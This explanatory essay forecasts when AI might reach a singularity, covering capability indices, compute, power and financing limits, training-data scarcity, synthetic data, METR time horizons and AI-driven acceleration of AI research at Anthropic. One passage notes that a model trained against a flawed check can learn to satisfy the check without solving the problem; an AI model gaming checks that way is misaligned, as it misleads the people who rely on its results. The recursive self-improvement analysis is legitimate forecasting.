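The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 136.6 that month, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 two years later. Epoch AI finds a rise of only 6 points a year among models without reasoning. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 90% acceleration starting slightly earlier, in April 2024.

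Faster growth in hardware can't explain this acceleration, because the growth of new computing capacity had just fallen from sixfold a year to about 2.5-fold, and the best models were using only modestly more training compute than GPT-4. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration roughly coincided with reasoning models and more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts. Money still helped by paying for the experiments, but a forecast based on training compute alone would have missed the most important change of the period.

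Epoch AI's index has no level that stands for AGI, let alone for a singularity. Extending the current trend gives a score of around 430 in 2045, but that score is meaningless because no existing test could distinguish a system at 430 from one at 300. As with chess ratings, a straight-line rise in the index doesn't show that progress is merely linear. When the index was launched, five points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon. If that still holds, the current rise of 14 points a year means the time horizon doubles every 4.3 months.

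Changes in the slope are more informative. If AI systems began to speed up AI research a great deal, the line should bend upwards. It has been straight since September 2024, which is some evidence that any such effect was still too weak to show by late 2026. An upward bend would not be enough to show that AI was speeding up research, because the line also bent in 2024 after people found a better way to train models.

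A single number also doesn't show how a model's performance differs between fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167.

High benchmark scores don't guarantee good work either. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them as they would grade a colleague. The two leaders, Fable 5.1 and Astra, averaged 65%. Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models specifically to do well on them. In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models, including the two at the top of the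 index, met the standard for an employee. Epoch AI's tasks are a small sample from one workplace, but an AI that can take over research would have to do this kind of work.

### Power and chips until 2030

Epoch AI's 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined these limits as well as the supply of training data, and judged a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations feasible by 2030.

| Limit | Expected by 2030 | Largest possible run (operations) |
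|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across linked sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips available for training | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Delays between successive steps of the computation | – | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

According to the study's forecast, power would run short first. The calculation starts from Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which trained on 16,000 H100 chips drawing 27 megawatts. A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations is 5,000 times as large. More efficient chips would cut the power needed by a factor of 4, simpler arithmetic by 2 and longer training by 3, for a combined factor of 24. The larger run would therefore need roughly 200 times the power of the Llama run, or about 6 gigawatts.

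Data centre construction has since gone faster than this path required. If power use grew steadily from 27 megawatts to 6 gigawatts, the largest training run would use around 160 megawatts in 2026, whereas the largest data centres are now approaching a gigawatt. Chips are also plentiful by the study's standards. Manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. If that total grew 2.5-fold a year, it would pass 100 million in late 2027, though many companies would share them.

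The 2030 target of 2 × 10²⁹ operations therefore still looks attainable. It is 400 times the computation used to train Grok 4, and at fourfold growth a year the largest training run would reach it in late 2029. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published a year after the first study, again found continued growth feasible. It named investor sentiment, regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most likely reasons for a slowdown.

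Limits on training time may slow this growth before then. Epoch AI finds that training runs have become about 1.4 times as long every year since 2020, and expects them to reach about nine months around 2027. Runs longer than that make little economic sense, partly because a developer that starts later can use better chips and algorithms. Once runs stop getting longer, fivefold annual growth in training compute would fall to about 3.6-fold, unless developers added chips faster to compensate.

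### When the leading labs run out of other people's chips

The leading labs have been growing faster than the chip industry, which they can do only by taking a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI's data centre capacity went from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. Because its chips also improved, its computing power grew about fourfold a year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025.

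The next table shows when the two companies would reach 80%, starting from 20%. The first row uses the growth rates in Epoch AI's illustration. The other rows use its newer estimate for chip sales or the fivefold growth of the largest training runs.

| Yearly growth of the two labs | Yearly growth of the world's AI computing | Share reaches 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 3 times | Late 2030 |
| 4 times | 2.5 times | End of 2028 |
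| 5 times | 3 times | Autumn 2028 |
| 5 times | 2.5 times | End of 2027 |

Google, Meta and others want the same chips, so the labs may reach the limit on their computing sooner. They could then put more of their computing into one training run, but if training already gets a third, this would at most triple the amount, which is less than one year's growth at a fourfold annual rate. It would also leave fewer chips for customers. Supply is already tight. Epoch AI reports that rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May.

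Once AI labs' spending reached the largest share of world output it could take, it could grow only as fast as total production. With chips improving 49% a year, increasing computing fourfold each year would require spending to rise about 2.7-fold annually. Epoch AI takes $1 trillion, close to 1% of world output, as a possible starting point for 2027. Spending would have to reach $2.7 trillion in 2028, $7 trillion in 2029 and $19 trillion in 2030, nearly a fifth of today's world economy. Epoch AI concludes that this would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated economic growth. Even at the present growth rate of 70% a year, spending would rise from 1% of world output to 10% in a little over four years, by about 2031.

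### Will investors keep paying?

Investors are still willing to lend large sums for AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt raised for Anthropic's expansion, which the company announced when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Lenders committed $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips and about $15 billion for five data centres. Separate companies borrow the money, own the equipment and repay the debt from Anthropic's lease payments, so Anthropic didn't need the cash itself. Epoch AI therefore thinks finance is unlikely to be the main limit on computing power in the near term. Anthropic's revenue had risen above $47 billion by May 2026, which makes its promises to pay more believable.

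However, the financing depends heavily on two suppliers. Broadcom backs $30 billion of the chip debt, and Google backs the data centre leases. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of the debt that Broadcom backs but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion it doesn't, partly because that portion would be repaid last. Broadcom and its partners want to extend this arrangement to more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. At the same price per gigawatt, the chips alone would cost around $700 billion.

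Google spent $9.1 billion more cash than it took in during the third quarter of 2026, though a European fine and stocks of chips for sale contributed to the shortfall. Amazon and Meta also had negative free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending. By Fitzgerald's count, the four big spenders together still had $62 billion left over the previous twelve months, 70% less than a year earlier. The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) reports that investors were losing patience and that Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion in market value in one day.

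The companies still promised to spend more in 2027. Fitzgerald thinks a combined trillion dollars is likely. According to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026), Bank of America estimates up to $1.16 trillion, about $163 billion more than the companies' cash flow would cover. Spending growth therefore looks fairly secure in 2027, but after 2028 it requires either much higher AI revenue or lenders who continue to expect that revenue.

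### Could better algorithms replace the money?

*Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5*, a forum post written before GPT-5, predicted that growth in the scale of training runs would fall back towards historical rates unless GPT-5 could do research, and that most later gains would come from software. Software did produce much of the progress, sooner than predicted, but investment kept rising quickly.

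Epoch AI doesn't expect progress to stop if spending levels off, because companies would still add chips every year, the chips would improve, and researchers would find better ways to use them. Counting only raw operations may understate the gains from better hardware. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives a one-year increase of 4.6-fold in the capacity to run AI agents, compared with 2.6-fold in computing power. The figures differ because agents also depend on memory and on communication between chips.

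If training compute grows fivefold a year from Grok 4 until the end of 2028 and spending then stops growing, compute will grow only as fast as chips improve, 1.49-fold a year. If algorithms also make the same compute 1.7 times as effective every year, the rate implied by the OpenAI figure for 2012 to 2019, the timing of AGI depends largely on how far beyond Grok 4 it would have to be.

| Increase needed over Grok 4 | Year reached without better algorithms | Year reached with better algorithms |
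|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 2032 | 2028 |
| 1 million times | 2049 | 2035 |
| 1 billion times | 2066 | 2043 |

Algorithms make the larger increases possible before 2045 even though spending has stopped growing. But 1.7 is an old estimate, and progress in algorithms is uneven. Reasoning techniques saved a factor of about ten in pre-training within a short time, and another such discovery may not follow. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so a freeze in spending would probably slow algorithmic progress too and move the dates towards those in the middle column. If AI systems took over the research, the dates could move the other way.

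## Data growth as a reason to expect it sooner

People and businesses produce more data every year, and popular accounts treat this as another reason to expect an early singularity, since machines should then learn ever faster. But most of this data is useless for training, and the public text that language models mainly learn from grows by only a few percent a year. Data speeds up progress mostly in mathematics, programming and other fields where a computer can check the answers, because developers can generate as much training material in those fields as they can afford.

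### Where the zettabytes come from

The usual figures for data growth come from the market research company IDC, which counts in zettabytes (10²¹ bytes, or a trillion gigabytes). *The Digitization of the World* (Reinsel, Gantz and Rydning, 2018), a white paper sponsored by the hard-drive maker Seagate, estimated 33 zettabytes for 2018 and forecast 175 for 2025. *Flying Blind in a 17 PB/s Data Storm* (Larini, 2026), by IDC's chief executive, gives 6.9 petabytes a second for 2025 and forecasts 17.1 for 2029. This is equivalent to about 218 zettabytes a year rising to 539, or 25% annual growth.

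These figures measure activity more than knowledge. IDC covers more than 70 kinds of device, from phones and medical scanners to vending machines, and estimates how many of each are in use and how much data they capture, create or copy. Datanami's *Global DataSphere to Hit 175 Zettabytes by 2025, IDC Says* points out that the total doesn't separate creating data from copying or moving it. A film that a million households stream presumably counts a million times.

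Most of the data soon disappears. IDC's *Data Creation and Replication Will Grow at a Faster Rate* says that less than 2% of the new data from 2020 survived into 2021. Redmond Channel Partner (2021) puts the 2020 total at 64.2 zettabytes, so people and companies kept at most 1.3 zettabytes. Larini says that only a tenth of all data is original content. IDC finds that video equipment such as surveillance cameras produces most of the data from connected devices.

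A model could learn very little from most of this data, even if developers could get it. Extra copies contain nothing new, a night of footage from an empty car park is almost entirely predictable, and machine logs mostly record normal operation.

### How much text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Will we run out of data?*, a study from Epoch AI, estimated the stock of public text that people have written. They started from the indexed web, the pages that search engines list. It has about 250 billion pages with 7,000 bytes of plain text each, and a token takes about four bytes:

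250 × 10⁹ × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens.

Their median, which allows for the uncertainty in each factor, is 510 trillion, with a 95% confidence interval of 130 to 2,100 trillion. This is a small amount of data. The plain text of those 250 billion pages comes to 1.75 petabytes, and by Larini's figure the world generates that much data every quarter of a second. A single self-driving car would generate as much in 24 days, at the 3 terabytes an hour that Reinsel and colleagues estimate.

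Villalobos and colleagues conclude from filtering experiments that developers can use only 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without making their models much worse. They then allow for training on the same text several times, which increases the supply up to fivefold. They estimate an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

| Quantity | Size | Growth per year |
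|---|---|---|
| All data generated worldwide | 218 zettabytes in 2025 | 1.25-fold |
| Text on the indexed web | 510 trillion tokens | 1- to 1.1-fold |
| Usable text, allowing for repeats | 300 trillion tokens | Roughly the same |
| Largest known training sets | 10 to 15 trillion tokens in 2024 | 2.4- to 3.7-fold |

How fast the web is growing is uncertain. Google's index seems to have stayed about the same size for a decade, while *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) uses a growth rate of 3% a year. At either rate, web text grows far more slowly than the training sets developers draw from it, and training compute grows faster still.

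Images and video add less training data than their size suggests. Villalobos and colleagues count one image or one second of video as about 30 tokens, so all the images on the web come to 300 trillion tokens and all the video to 1,350 trillion. They conclude that this is too little to prevent a shortage. The 30-token figure is a rough assumption, though, and a training method that extracted much more from each second of video would make video more useful than this estimate implies, especially for skills that involve the physical world.

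### The forecast for 2028

If training sets of 10 trillion tokens in 2024 grow 2.4-fold a year, they will reach 300 trillion after 3.9 years, in 2028. Villalobos and colleagues combined this extrapolation with one based on training compute and also got a median of 2028, with an 80% interval of 2026 to 2032. Many developers train small models on extra text because they are cheaper to run. A moderate amount of this "overtraining" would bring the date forward to 2027, and an extreme amount to 2025.

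An earlier version of the forecast has failed. In 2022 the same group expected high-quality text to run out by 2024, because it estimated the supply at about 10 trillion tokens. Other researchers found that carefully filtered web text could outperform hand-picked books and papers, and that models could be trained on the same text several times without much loss. These findings raised the estimate about thirtyfold, so another large revision would not be surprising.

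Elon Musk claimed in January 2025 that the human data had already run out the year before, as Fortune (2025) reported. The largest known training run doesn't suggest so. By the rule that Villalobos and colleagues use, a run of C operations works best with

D = √(20C ÷ 6)

tokens, because training takes about 6 operations per token for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model), and about 20 tokens per parameter give the best results. Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ operations would have called for 41 trillion tokens, even if xAI had spent all of them on pre-training. That is about a seventh of the median stock, and it fits Epoch AI's undated estimate that the largest models use tens of trillions of words.

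Villalobos and colleagues expected a training run of about 5 × 10²⁸ operations to use up the available text. If training compute grew fourfold each year from Grok 4's level, it would reach that size in late 2028, so the median of 2028 still looks reasonable. But developers often keep the size of their training sets secret, and one developer could be much closer to the limit than its competitors. Some kinds of text are also scarcer than others. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists non-English text, good code, mathematics and medicine as scarce.

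The training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations that Epoch AI considers feasible by 2030 would ideally use about 820 trillion tokens, nearly three times the median estimate of the stock of text. Developers could train on less text by making the model larger. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that this would let developers efficiently use up to another hundredfold more compute before progress levels off, which is about three years of growth at recent rates.

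Finding more human text would help only briefly. Social networks and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens, but even if developers could use all of it, that would delay the shortage by only a year and a half, and it would gravely violate users' privacy. Ten million people writing full time could add 70 trillion words a year, which would cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages, but by 2028 that would cover only about a fifth of one year's growth in training sets.

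### Reading the same text again

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained small models on the same text up to 16 times and compared them with models that had read only fresh text. Suppose a model reads U tokens several times, D tokens in total, and ends up as good as a model that read U_eq fresh tokens once. Then each repeated token is worth

η = (U_eq − U) ÷ (D − U)

of a fresh one. If reading a billion tokens twice is as good as reading 1.9 billion fresh ones, for example, η is 0.9.

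A second pass over the same text was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as an equal amount of fresh text. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four or five passes for models trained on a usual amount of text for their size, and after about ten for models trained on fifteen times as much. Muennighoff and colleagues had also found earlier that up to four passes were nearly as good as fresh text, according to the summary in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026).

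If each repeat is worth half as much as the first pass, five passes over a text are worth as much as new text three times its length (1 + 4 × ½), and ten passes are worth five and a half times. This is good support for the factor of up to five that Villalobos and colleagues used. Their forecast therefore already includes repetition, which can't postpone the shortage a second time.

*Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that too many passes over the same text eventually make a model worse at predicting new text. Chai and Xiong found that, with a fixed amount of text, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. The number barely changed when the text grew along with the model, but in a shortage the text no longer grows. Leading models are far larger than any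 in these experiments, so the results may not carry over exactly.

### Training on machine-written text

Models can write far more text than people do. OpenAI's models reportedly produced 100 billion words a day by 2024. That is about 46 trillion tokens a year, three times what Meta used to train Llama 3. It is much less clear what a new model can learn from such text.

In 2023 Shumailov and colleagues studied a series of models, each trained on the output of the one before. According to Villalobos and colleagues' summary, the models can lose information about the original human text, and their output becomes more uniform and less realistic with every generation. Researchers call this "model collapse".

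A toy example shows how it happens. The model is a bell curve fitted to 100 numbers, and each new curve is fitted to 100 numbers drawn from the previous one. A sample varies slightly less around its own average than its source does, so the variance shrinks by 1% per round on average. After 100 rounds 37% is left, and after 500 rounds less than 1%. Unusual values disappear first and do not return. But if half the numbers in every round come from the original source, the variance settles only about 1% below its starting level.

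Real models are much more complicated, but mixing human and synthetic data seems to help them too. Villalobos and colleagues cite four studies in which it reduced the damage, including Shumailov's own and a 2024 study by Gerstgrasser and colleagues. More varied synthetic data also helped. Developers can easily keep human text in the mixture because they still have what they collected before machine-written pages became common. Collapse is therefore a serious risk mainly for a developer who replaces human text with model output and doesn't check the result.

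So Dilmegani is probably right to call corruption by synthetic data a solvable problem, but preventing that damage would not by itself improve models. A model's unfiltered output contains no facts about the world that the model didn't already have. Villalobos and colleagues also cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which repeated training on synthetic data brought diminishing or even negative returns. By mid-2024, researchers had not yet shown that synthetic data could replace human-written data for general text.

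### Tasks with checkable answers

A reliable check adds information that unfiltered output lacks, namely which solutions are correct. A model that solves a certain kind of mathematics problem once in 20 attempts will produce about five correct solutions in 100 attempts, and a program can keep only those. Training the model on them makes success more likely next time, and the model can then move on to harder problems. Reinforcement learning does much the same by rewarding successful attempts.

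Game-playing programs showed early on that a system can learn a great deal from data it generates itself. AlphaZero learned from games against itself, and AlphaGeometry trained purely on synthetic data from attempts to solve geometry problems. For language models, the best evidence is the faster rise in Epoch AI's capabilities index since the first reasoning models appeared. Not all of the acceleration comes from training on checkable tasks, because reasoning models also spend more time on each answer. Still, progress sped up while the stock of human text was hardly growing.

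The method works only if the model sometimes succeeds. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts, 100 attempts have a 0.01% chance of producing anything to learn from. Each attempt also takes computing power, so developers who train models on practice instead of text become more dependent on chips and investment. And if the check on a model's answers is flawed, the model can learn to satisfy the check without solving the problem.

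Data therefore drives progress in mathematics, programming and games. For general knowledge and less common languages, a shortage of data could start to limit progress in the next few years. The limit is probably tighter for skills whose results are hard to judge or slow to arrive, such as running a business, treating a chronic illness or choosing a research question. The workplace tasks on which Hong and colleagues found that the best models fell short are also hard to grade automatically. Villalobos and colleagues think that AI systems will probably have to learn from real-world observations and experiments to surpass human knowledge of the world. Many experiments take just as long with a faster computer.

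AI research has both kinds of task. A program can measure whether a new training method lowers a model's error, so AI systems can practise that part of the work, though each attempt requires a training run. It is much harder to check automatically whether an idea was worth trying.

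## Breakthroughs and AI research done by AI

Recent breakthroughs show that AI can improve suddenly, but nobody knows when the next one will come, so they aren't enough on their own to predict a date. A better reason to expect an early singularity is that AI systems now do part of AI research. At Anthropic, progress has roughly doubled in speed since October 2025, probably mostly because of this. The effect still seems too weak to keep progress accelerating without more and more chips and staff, but the estimates are rough, so this could be wrong.

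### What a breakthrough does to a forecast

In 2017 researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the network design behind nearly all of today's language models. Most earlier language models read a text one word at a time. A transformer processes all the words at once during training, so developers could spread the work over far more chips. Yet forecasts hardly changed for years. The median date for human-level AI was about 2056 in the 2016 survey that Thorstad cites and 2060 in the AI Impacts survey of 2022. A year later, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT and GPT-4, it was 2047. Sarma and colleagues report that the median for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116 over the same year. The 2016 survey may have worded its question differently, but most researchers seem to have changed their minds only when they saw what transformers could do, about six years after the breakthrough.

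Reasoning models made a difference sooner. Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen about 90% faster since April 2024, a few months before the first of these models came out. Nothing in the earlier trend pointed to this change. If a forecaster had extended the old trend that April and found that AI would reach some target in 2045, the new pace would move the date to 2035, because almost 21 years of progress would take only 11.

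A forecaster can still estimate how often such advances come. The first reasoning models came seven years after the transformer. If breakthroughs of this size arrive at random, once every seven years on average, the probability of waiting more than t years for the next one is e^(−t/7). The table shows when the last necessary breakthrough would arrive, counting from November 2026.

| Breakthroughs still needed for AGI | Median date | 90% range |
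|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2031 | 2027 to 2047 |
| 2 | 2038 | 2029 to 2060 |
| 3 | 2045 | 2032 to 2070 |

Khoja and Hiscott think AGI needs at least one breakthrough, but nobody knows how many. The seven-year average is also very uncertain, because it comes from a single gap between breakthroughs, and the rate could rise as more researchers, or AI systems, look for new ideas. The ranges are decades wide even when the rate is treated as known.

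Small improvements are easier to forecast than large breakthroughs. In a contest called the NanoGPT speedrun, participants try to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible. According to The Decoder, 82 improvements together made training 33 times as fast, an average gain of 4.4% each. METR estimates that people spent about 16 hours on each 1% gain, mostly on ideas that failed. Nobody could have predicted which ideas would work, but progress that adds up from many small steps is much steadier than progress that depends on one large step.

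### How long a task AI can finish

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of steady progress. METR gives AI systems tasks, mostly in software, and fits an S-curve showing how the success rate falls as the tasks take a skilled person longer. The time horizon usually reported is the task length at which a system succeeds half the time.

METR first put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes for 50% success but only 27 minutes for 80%, as The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports. These two figures determine the whole curve:

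odds of success = (289 ÷ t)^0.585,

with t in minutes. By this formula the model would complete about 22% of tasks that take a person a 40-hour week, but it would also fail 3% or 4% of tasks that take one minute. So a time horizon of almost five hours doesn't mean that anyone can rely on the model for five hours of work.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the best systems' time horizon has recently doubled about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, estimated an even shorter doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024.

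The longest time-horizon estimates are unreliable. METR estimated a time horizon of "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, and in May 2026 it warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. If a model completes nearly all the tasks, METR can't observe the task length at which its success rate falls to half, and has to extend the curve beyond its data. The uncertainty was already large for Opus 4.5, with a range extending past 20 hours, and METR attributed this to limited data.

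The next table takes the 16 hours at face value, starts from March 2026, when METR tested Mythos Preview, and extends each doubling time.

| Time horizon doubles every | Reaches a working month (167 hours) | Reaches a working year (2,000 hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | End of 2027 |
| 4 months | Spring 2027 | Summer 2028 |
| 7 months | Early 2028 | Spring 2030 |

All these dates are long before 2045, so the choice of doubling time matters less than whether the tasks resemble real research. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam argues that they don't, using OpenAI's records of its own research tasks. Over the first seven months of 2026, OpenAI's models reached 80% success without human help only on tasks that take a person roughly 15 minutes. On METR's tasks, the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview was three hours, twelve times as long. Naam concedes that the tasks differ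 too much for a strict comparison.

A factor of twelve would delay the dates by only about 14 months if both horizons doubled every four months. Naam's more serious point is that the horizon on OpenAI's tasks may not have been growing. The July result was similar to the seven-month average, whereas steady doubling would have put it well above. But the data stop in July. A chart from OpenAI in a post by Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI agents rising from about $150 that month to about $600 by late August. Willison guesses that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The researchers presumably found the agents more useful, though higher spending doesn't prove that the agents succeeded more often.

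### Why benchmark scores jump

On some benchmarks, AI systems have gone from failing most tasks to scoring nearly full marks in little over a year. In one, an AI system receives the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the results. Anthropic reports that AI systems succeeded roughly 20% of the time in 2024 and had saturated the benchmark fifteen months later. According to Stanford HAI (2026), tests designed to stay hard for years now remain hard for only months.

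Steady progress can produce such a jump even without a breakthrough. If the odds of success on a benchmark rise tenfold every year, AI systems that start at 1% will score 9% after one year, 50% after two, 91% after three and 99% after four. Scores start low, leap and then level off, although ability improves at the same rate throughout. A jump on one test is therefore weak evidence that progress has sped up. A bend in an index that combines many tests is better evidence, because easy and hard tests jump at different times.

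### When progress can speed itself up

Good's intelligence explosion requires more than AI that helps with AI research. The help has to grow faster than the difficulty of the work. Suppose that each gain in ability makes research s times as fast, and that the next gain takes h times as much research as the last. Then

waiting time for the next gain = (h ÷ s) × the previous waiting time.

If s is larger than h, the waiting times get shorter and progress accelerates. If s is smaller, they get longer and progress slows. The table shows one example of each, starting with a gain that takes twelve months.

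| | Speeds up (s = 1.5, h = 1.2) | Fades (s = 1.2, h = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| First gain | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second gain | 9.6 months | 15 months |
| Third gain | 7.7 months | 19 months |
| Tenth gain | 1.6 months | 89 months |
| All ten gains | 4.5 years | 33 years |

In the example where progress fades, AI makes research five times as fast by the tenth gain, but this speedup doesn't keep up with the rising difficulty. So evidence that AI speeds up research, even by a lot, doesn't show that an explosion is coming.

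The condition also doesn't depend on how fast progress is now. Doubling a company's research staff would halve every waiting time in the table, but the waits in the second column would still get longer. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes the same point with a more general model, in which self-amplification can begin before anyone notices an acceleration, and rapid progress can occur without it. Improvements that spread between companies count too, so the industry could meet the condition even if no single company does.

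Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call this a "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning that progress keeps speeding up without any growth in human labour or computing power. They avoid the term "recursive self-improvement" because people use it to mean different things. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) explains that some apply the term to any feedback from AI to AI research. Others reserve it for AI that works fully on its own. Anthropic, for example, uses it for a system that designs and develops its own successor. Anthropic says it has not reached that point and that doing so isn't inevitable.

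### AI's share of the research at Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, Claude does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, Claude "leads" the work, meaning it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

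Anthropic derived these figures from internal records such as Slack messages, using its own models as raters. A company that rates itself with its own product could easily be too generous, though the zero at AL5 suggests that the ratings were not simply flattering. The rise from under 1% to 26% is more informative than either figure alone, if the models rated both months by the same standard.

The share of research work that Claude does is not enough to show how much faster research is going, which requires measuring progress itself. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would go 1/(1 − 0.26), or 1.35, times as fast. If people also did their part twice as fast with Claude's help, it would go 2.7 times as fast.

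### Twice the pace since October 2025

METR studied the pace of AI progress at Anthropic between August and October 2026, with access to internal data, unreleased models and staff. The main result, reported in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on the company's own version of Epoch AI's index. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup.

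Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, after allowing for other uncertainties, METR thinks the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3. The index favours tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison period. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. Taken literally, this means that the pace would have risen to 1.2 times its old level without AI, and that AI added the other 0.7.

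Epoch AI's public index, by contrast, has risen in a straight line since September 2024. It covers all companies but only their released models, while METR could include Anthropic's newest internal ones. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that this difference matters. Anthropic's estimate in its Haiku model's documentation left out the latest internal models and was about 1.7. thezvi adds that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the result is unlikely to reflect what the reviewers hoped to find.

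Before METR published its report, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish says the company removed it because the details are commercially sensitive and would help other developers go faster. He promises a report with the company's own analysis. Both reasons are plausible, but Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public.

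Anthropic's employees estimated much larger gains for themselves. In informal polls, users of the best internal model said that it made them about twelve times as productive. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence, but they need not contradict the company's figure. If half of the work went twelve times as fast and the other half no faster, the whole would go

1 ÷ (½ + ½ ÷ 12) ≈ 1.8 times as fast.

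Even without an intelligence explosion, a constant doubling of the pace would bring the dates much closer. If AI would have reached some level in 2045 at the old pace, it would get there in about 2036 at 1.9 times that pace, or between 2033 and 2041 using METR's wider range. This assumes that the rest of the industry speeds up as much as Anthropic has, and that the gains extend beyond tasks that are easy to check.

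### Is the loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate how close AI research is to a self-sustaining acceleration. They find that raising Epoch AI's index by one point takes algorithms that are about 15% more efficient. They also assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have grown at about the same rate, both tripling every year. After each one-point gain, research effort must therefore be about 15% higher to keep the same pace. AI can supply this increase by itself only if each extra point makes research at least 15% more productive.

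They estimate the actual gain at 9% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best Claude model in February 2025, when AI's benefit to programmers was still doubtful. Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity, and the sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09. In the table above, h is therefore 1.15 and s is 1.09, so if staff and chips stopped growing, each point would take 5% or 6% longer than the last. After 14 points, or about a year of progress at the recent pace, a point would take twice as long as it does now.

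Naam is more sceptical, and says the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times as strong to sustain itself. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, less than a doubling would be enough. Much of the disagreement could come from the fourfold gain, which the economists consider very likely too high. They also cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Spread over the same 16 points, those gains are only 2% to 4% a point, so the loop would have to be about four to seven times as strong.

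The 15% threshold is just as uncertain. It is calculated from the rates at which algorithms improve and research effort grows, and the next table shows how much it changes if either rate is different.

| Algorithms improve each year | Research effort grows each year | Productivity gain needed per point |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3 times | 15% |
| 10 times | 3 times | 7% |
| 3 times | 9 times | 31% |

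Cunningham and colleagues also cite the tenfold rate as an estimate, and at that rate the 9% gain would already be enough. The last row is only an illustration, but research effort may well be growing faster than they assume. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. In its note, METR calls the calibration "very loose" and says it can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

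The gain per point also seems to be rising. In October, Anthropic's staff reported a twelvefold gain in productivity, double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. At 15% a point, productivity doubles after five points. If the polls were reliable and the newer model was less than five points better than Mythos 5, the latest gain passed the 15% threshold. If the newer model was ten points better, the gain was only 7% a point.

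thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts AI that develops its successors unaided less than a year away. The evidence doesn't go that far. Claude did none of Anthropic's research at AL5 in August, and McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, but it changed its mind about possible bottlenecks several times during the review and has little confidence in that conclusion.

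### How an acceleration could fade

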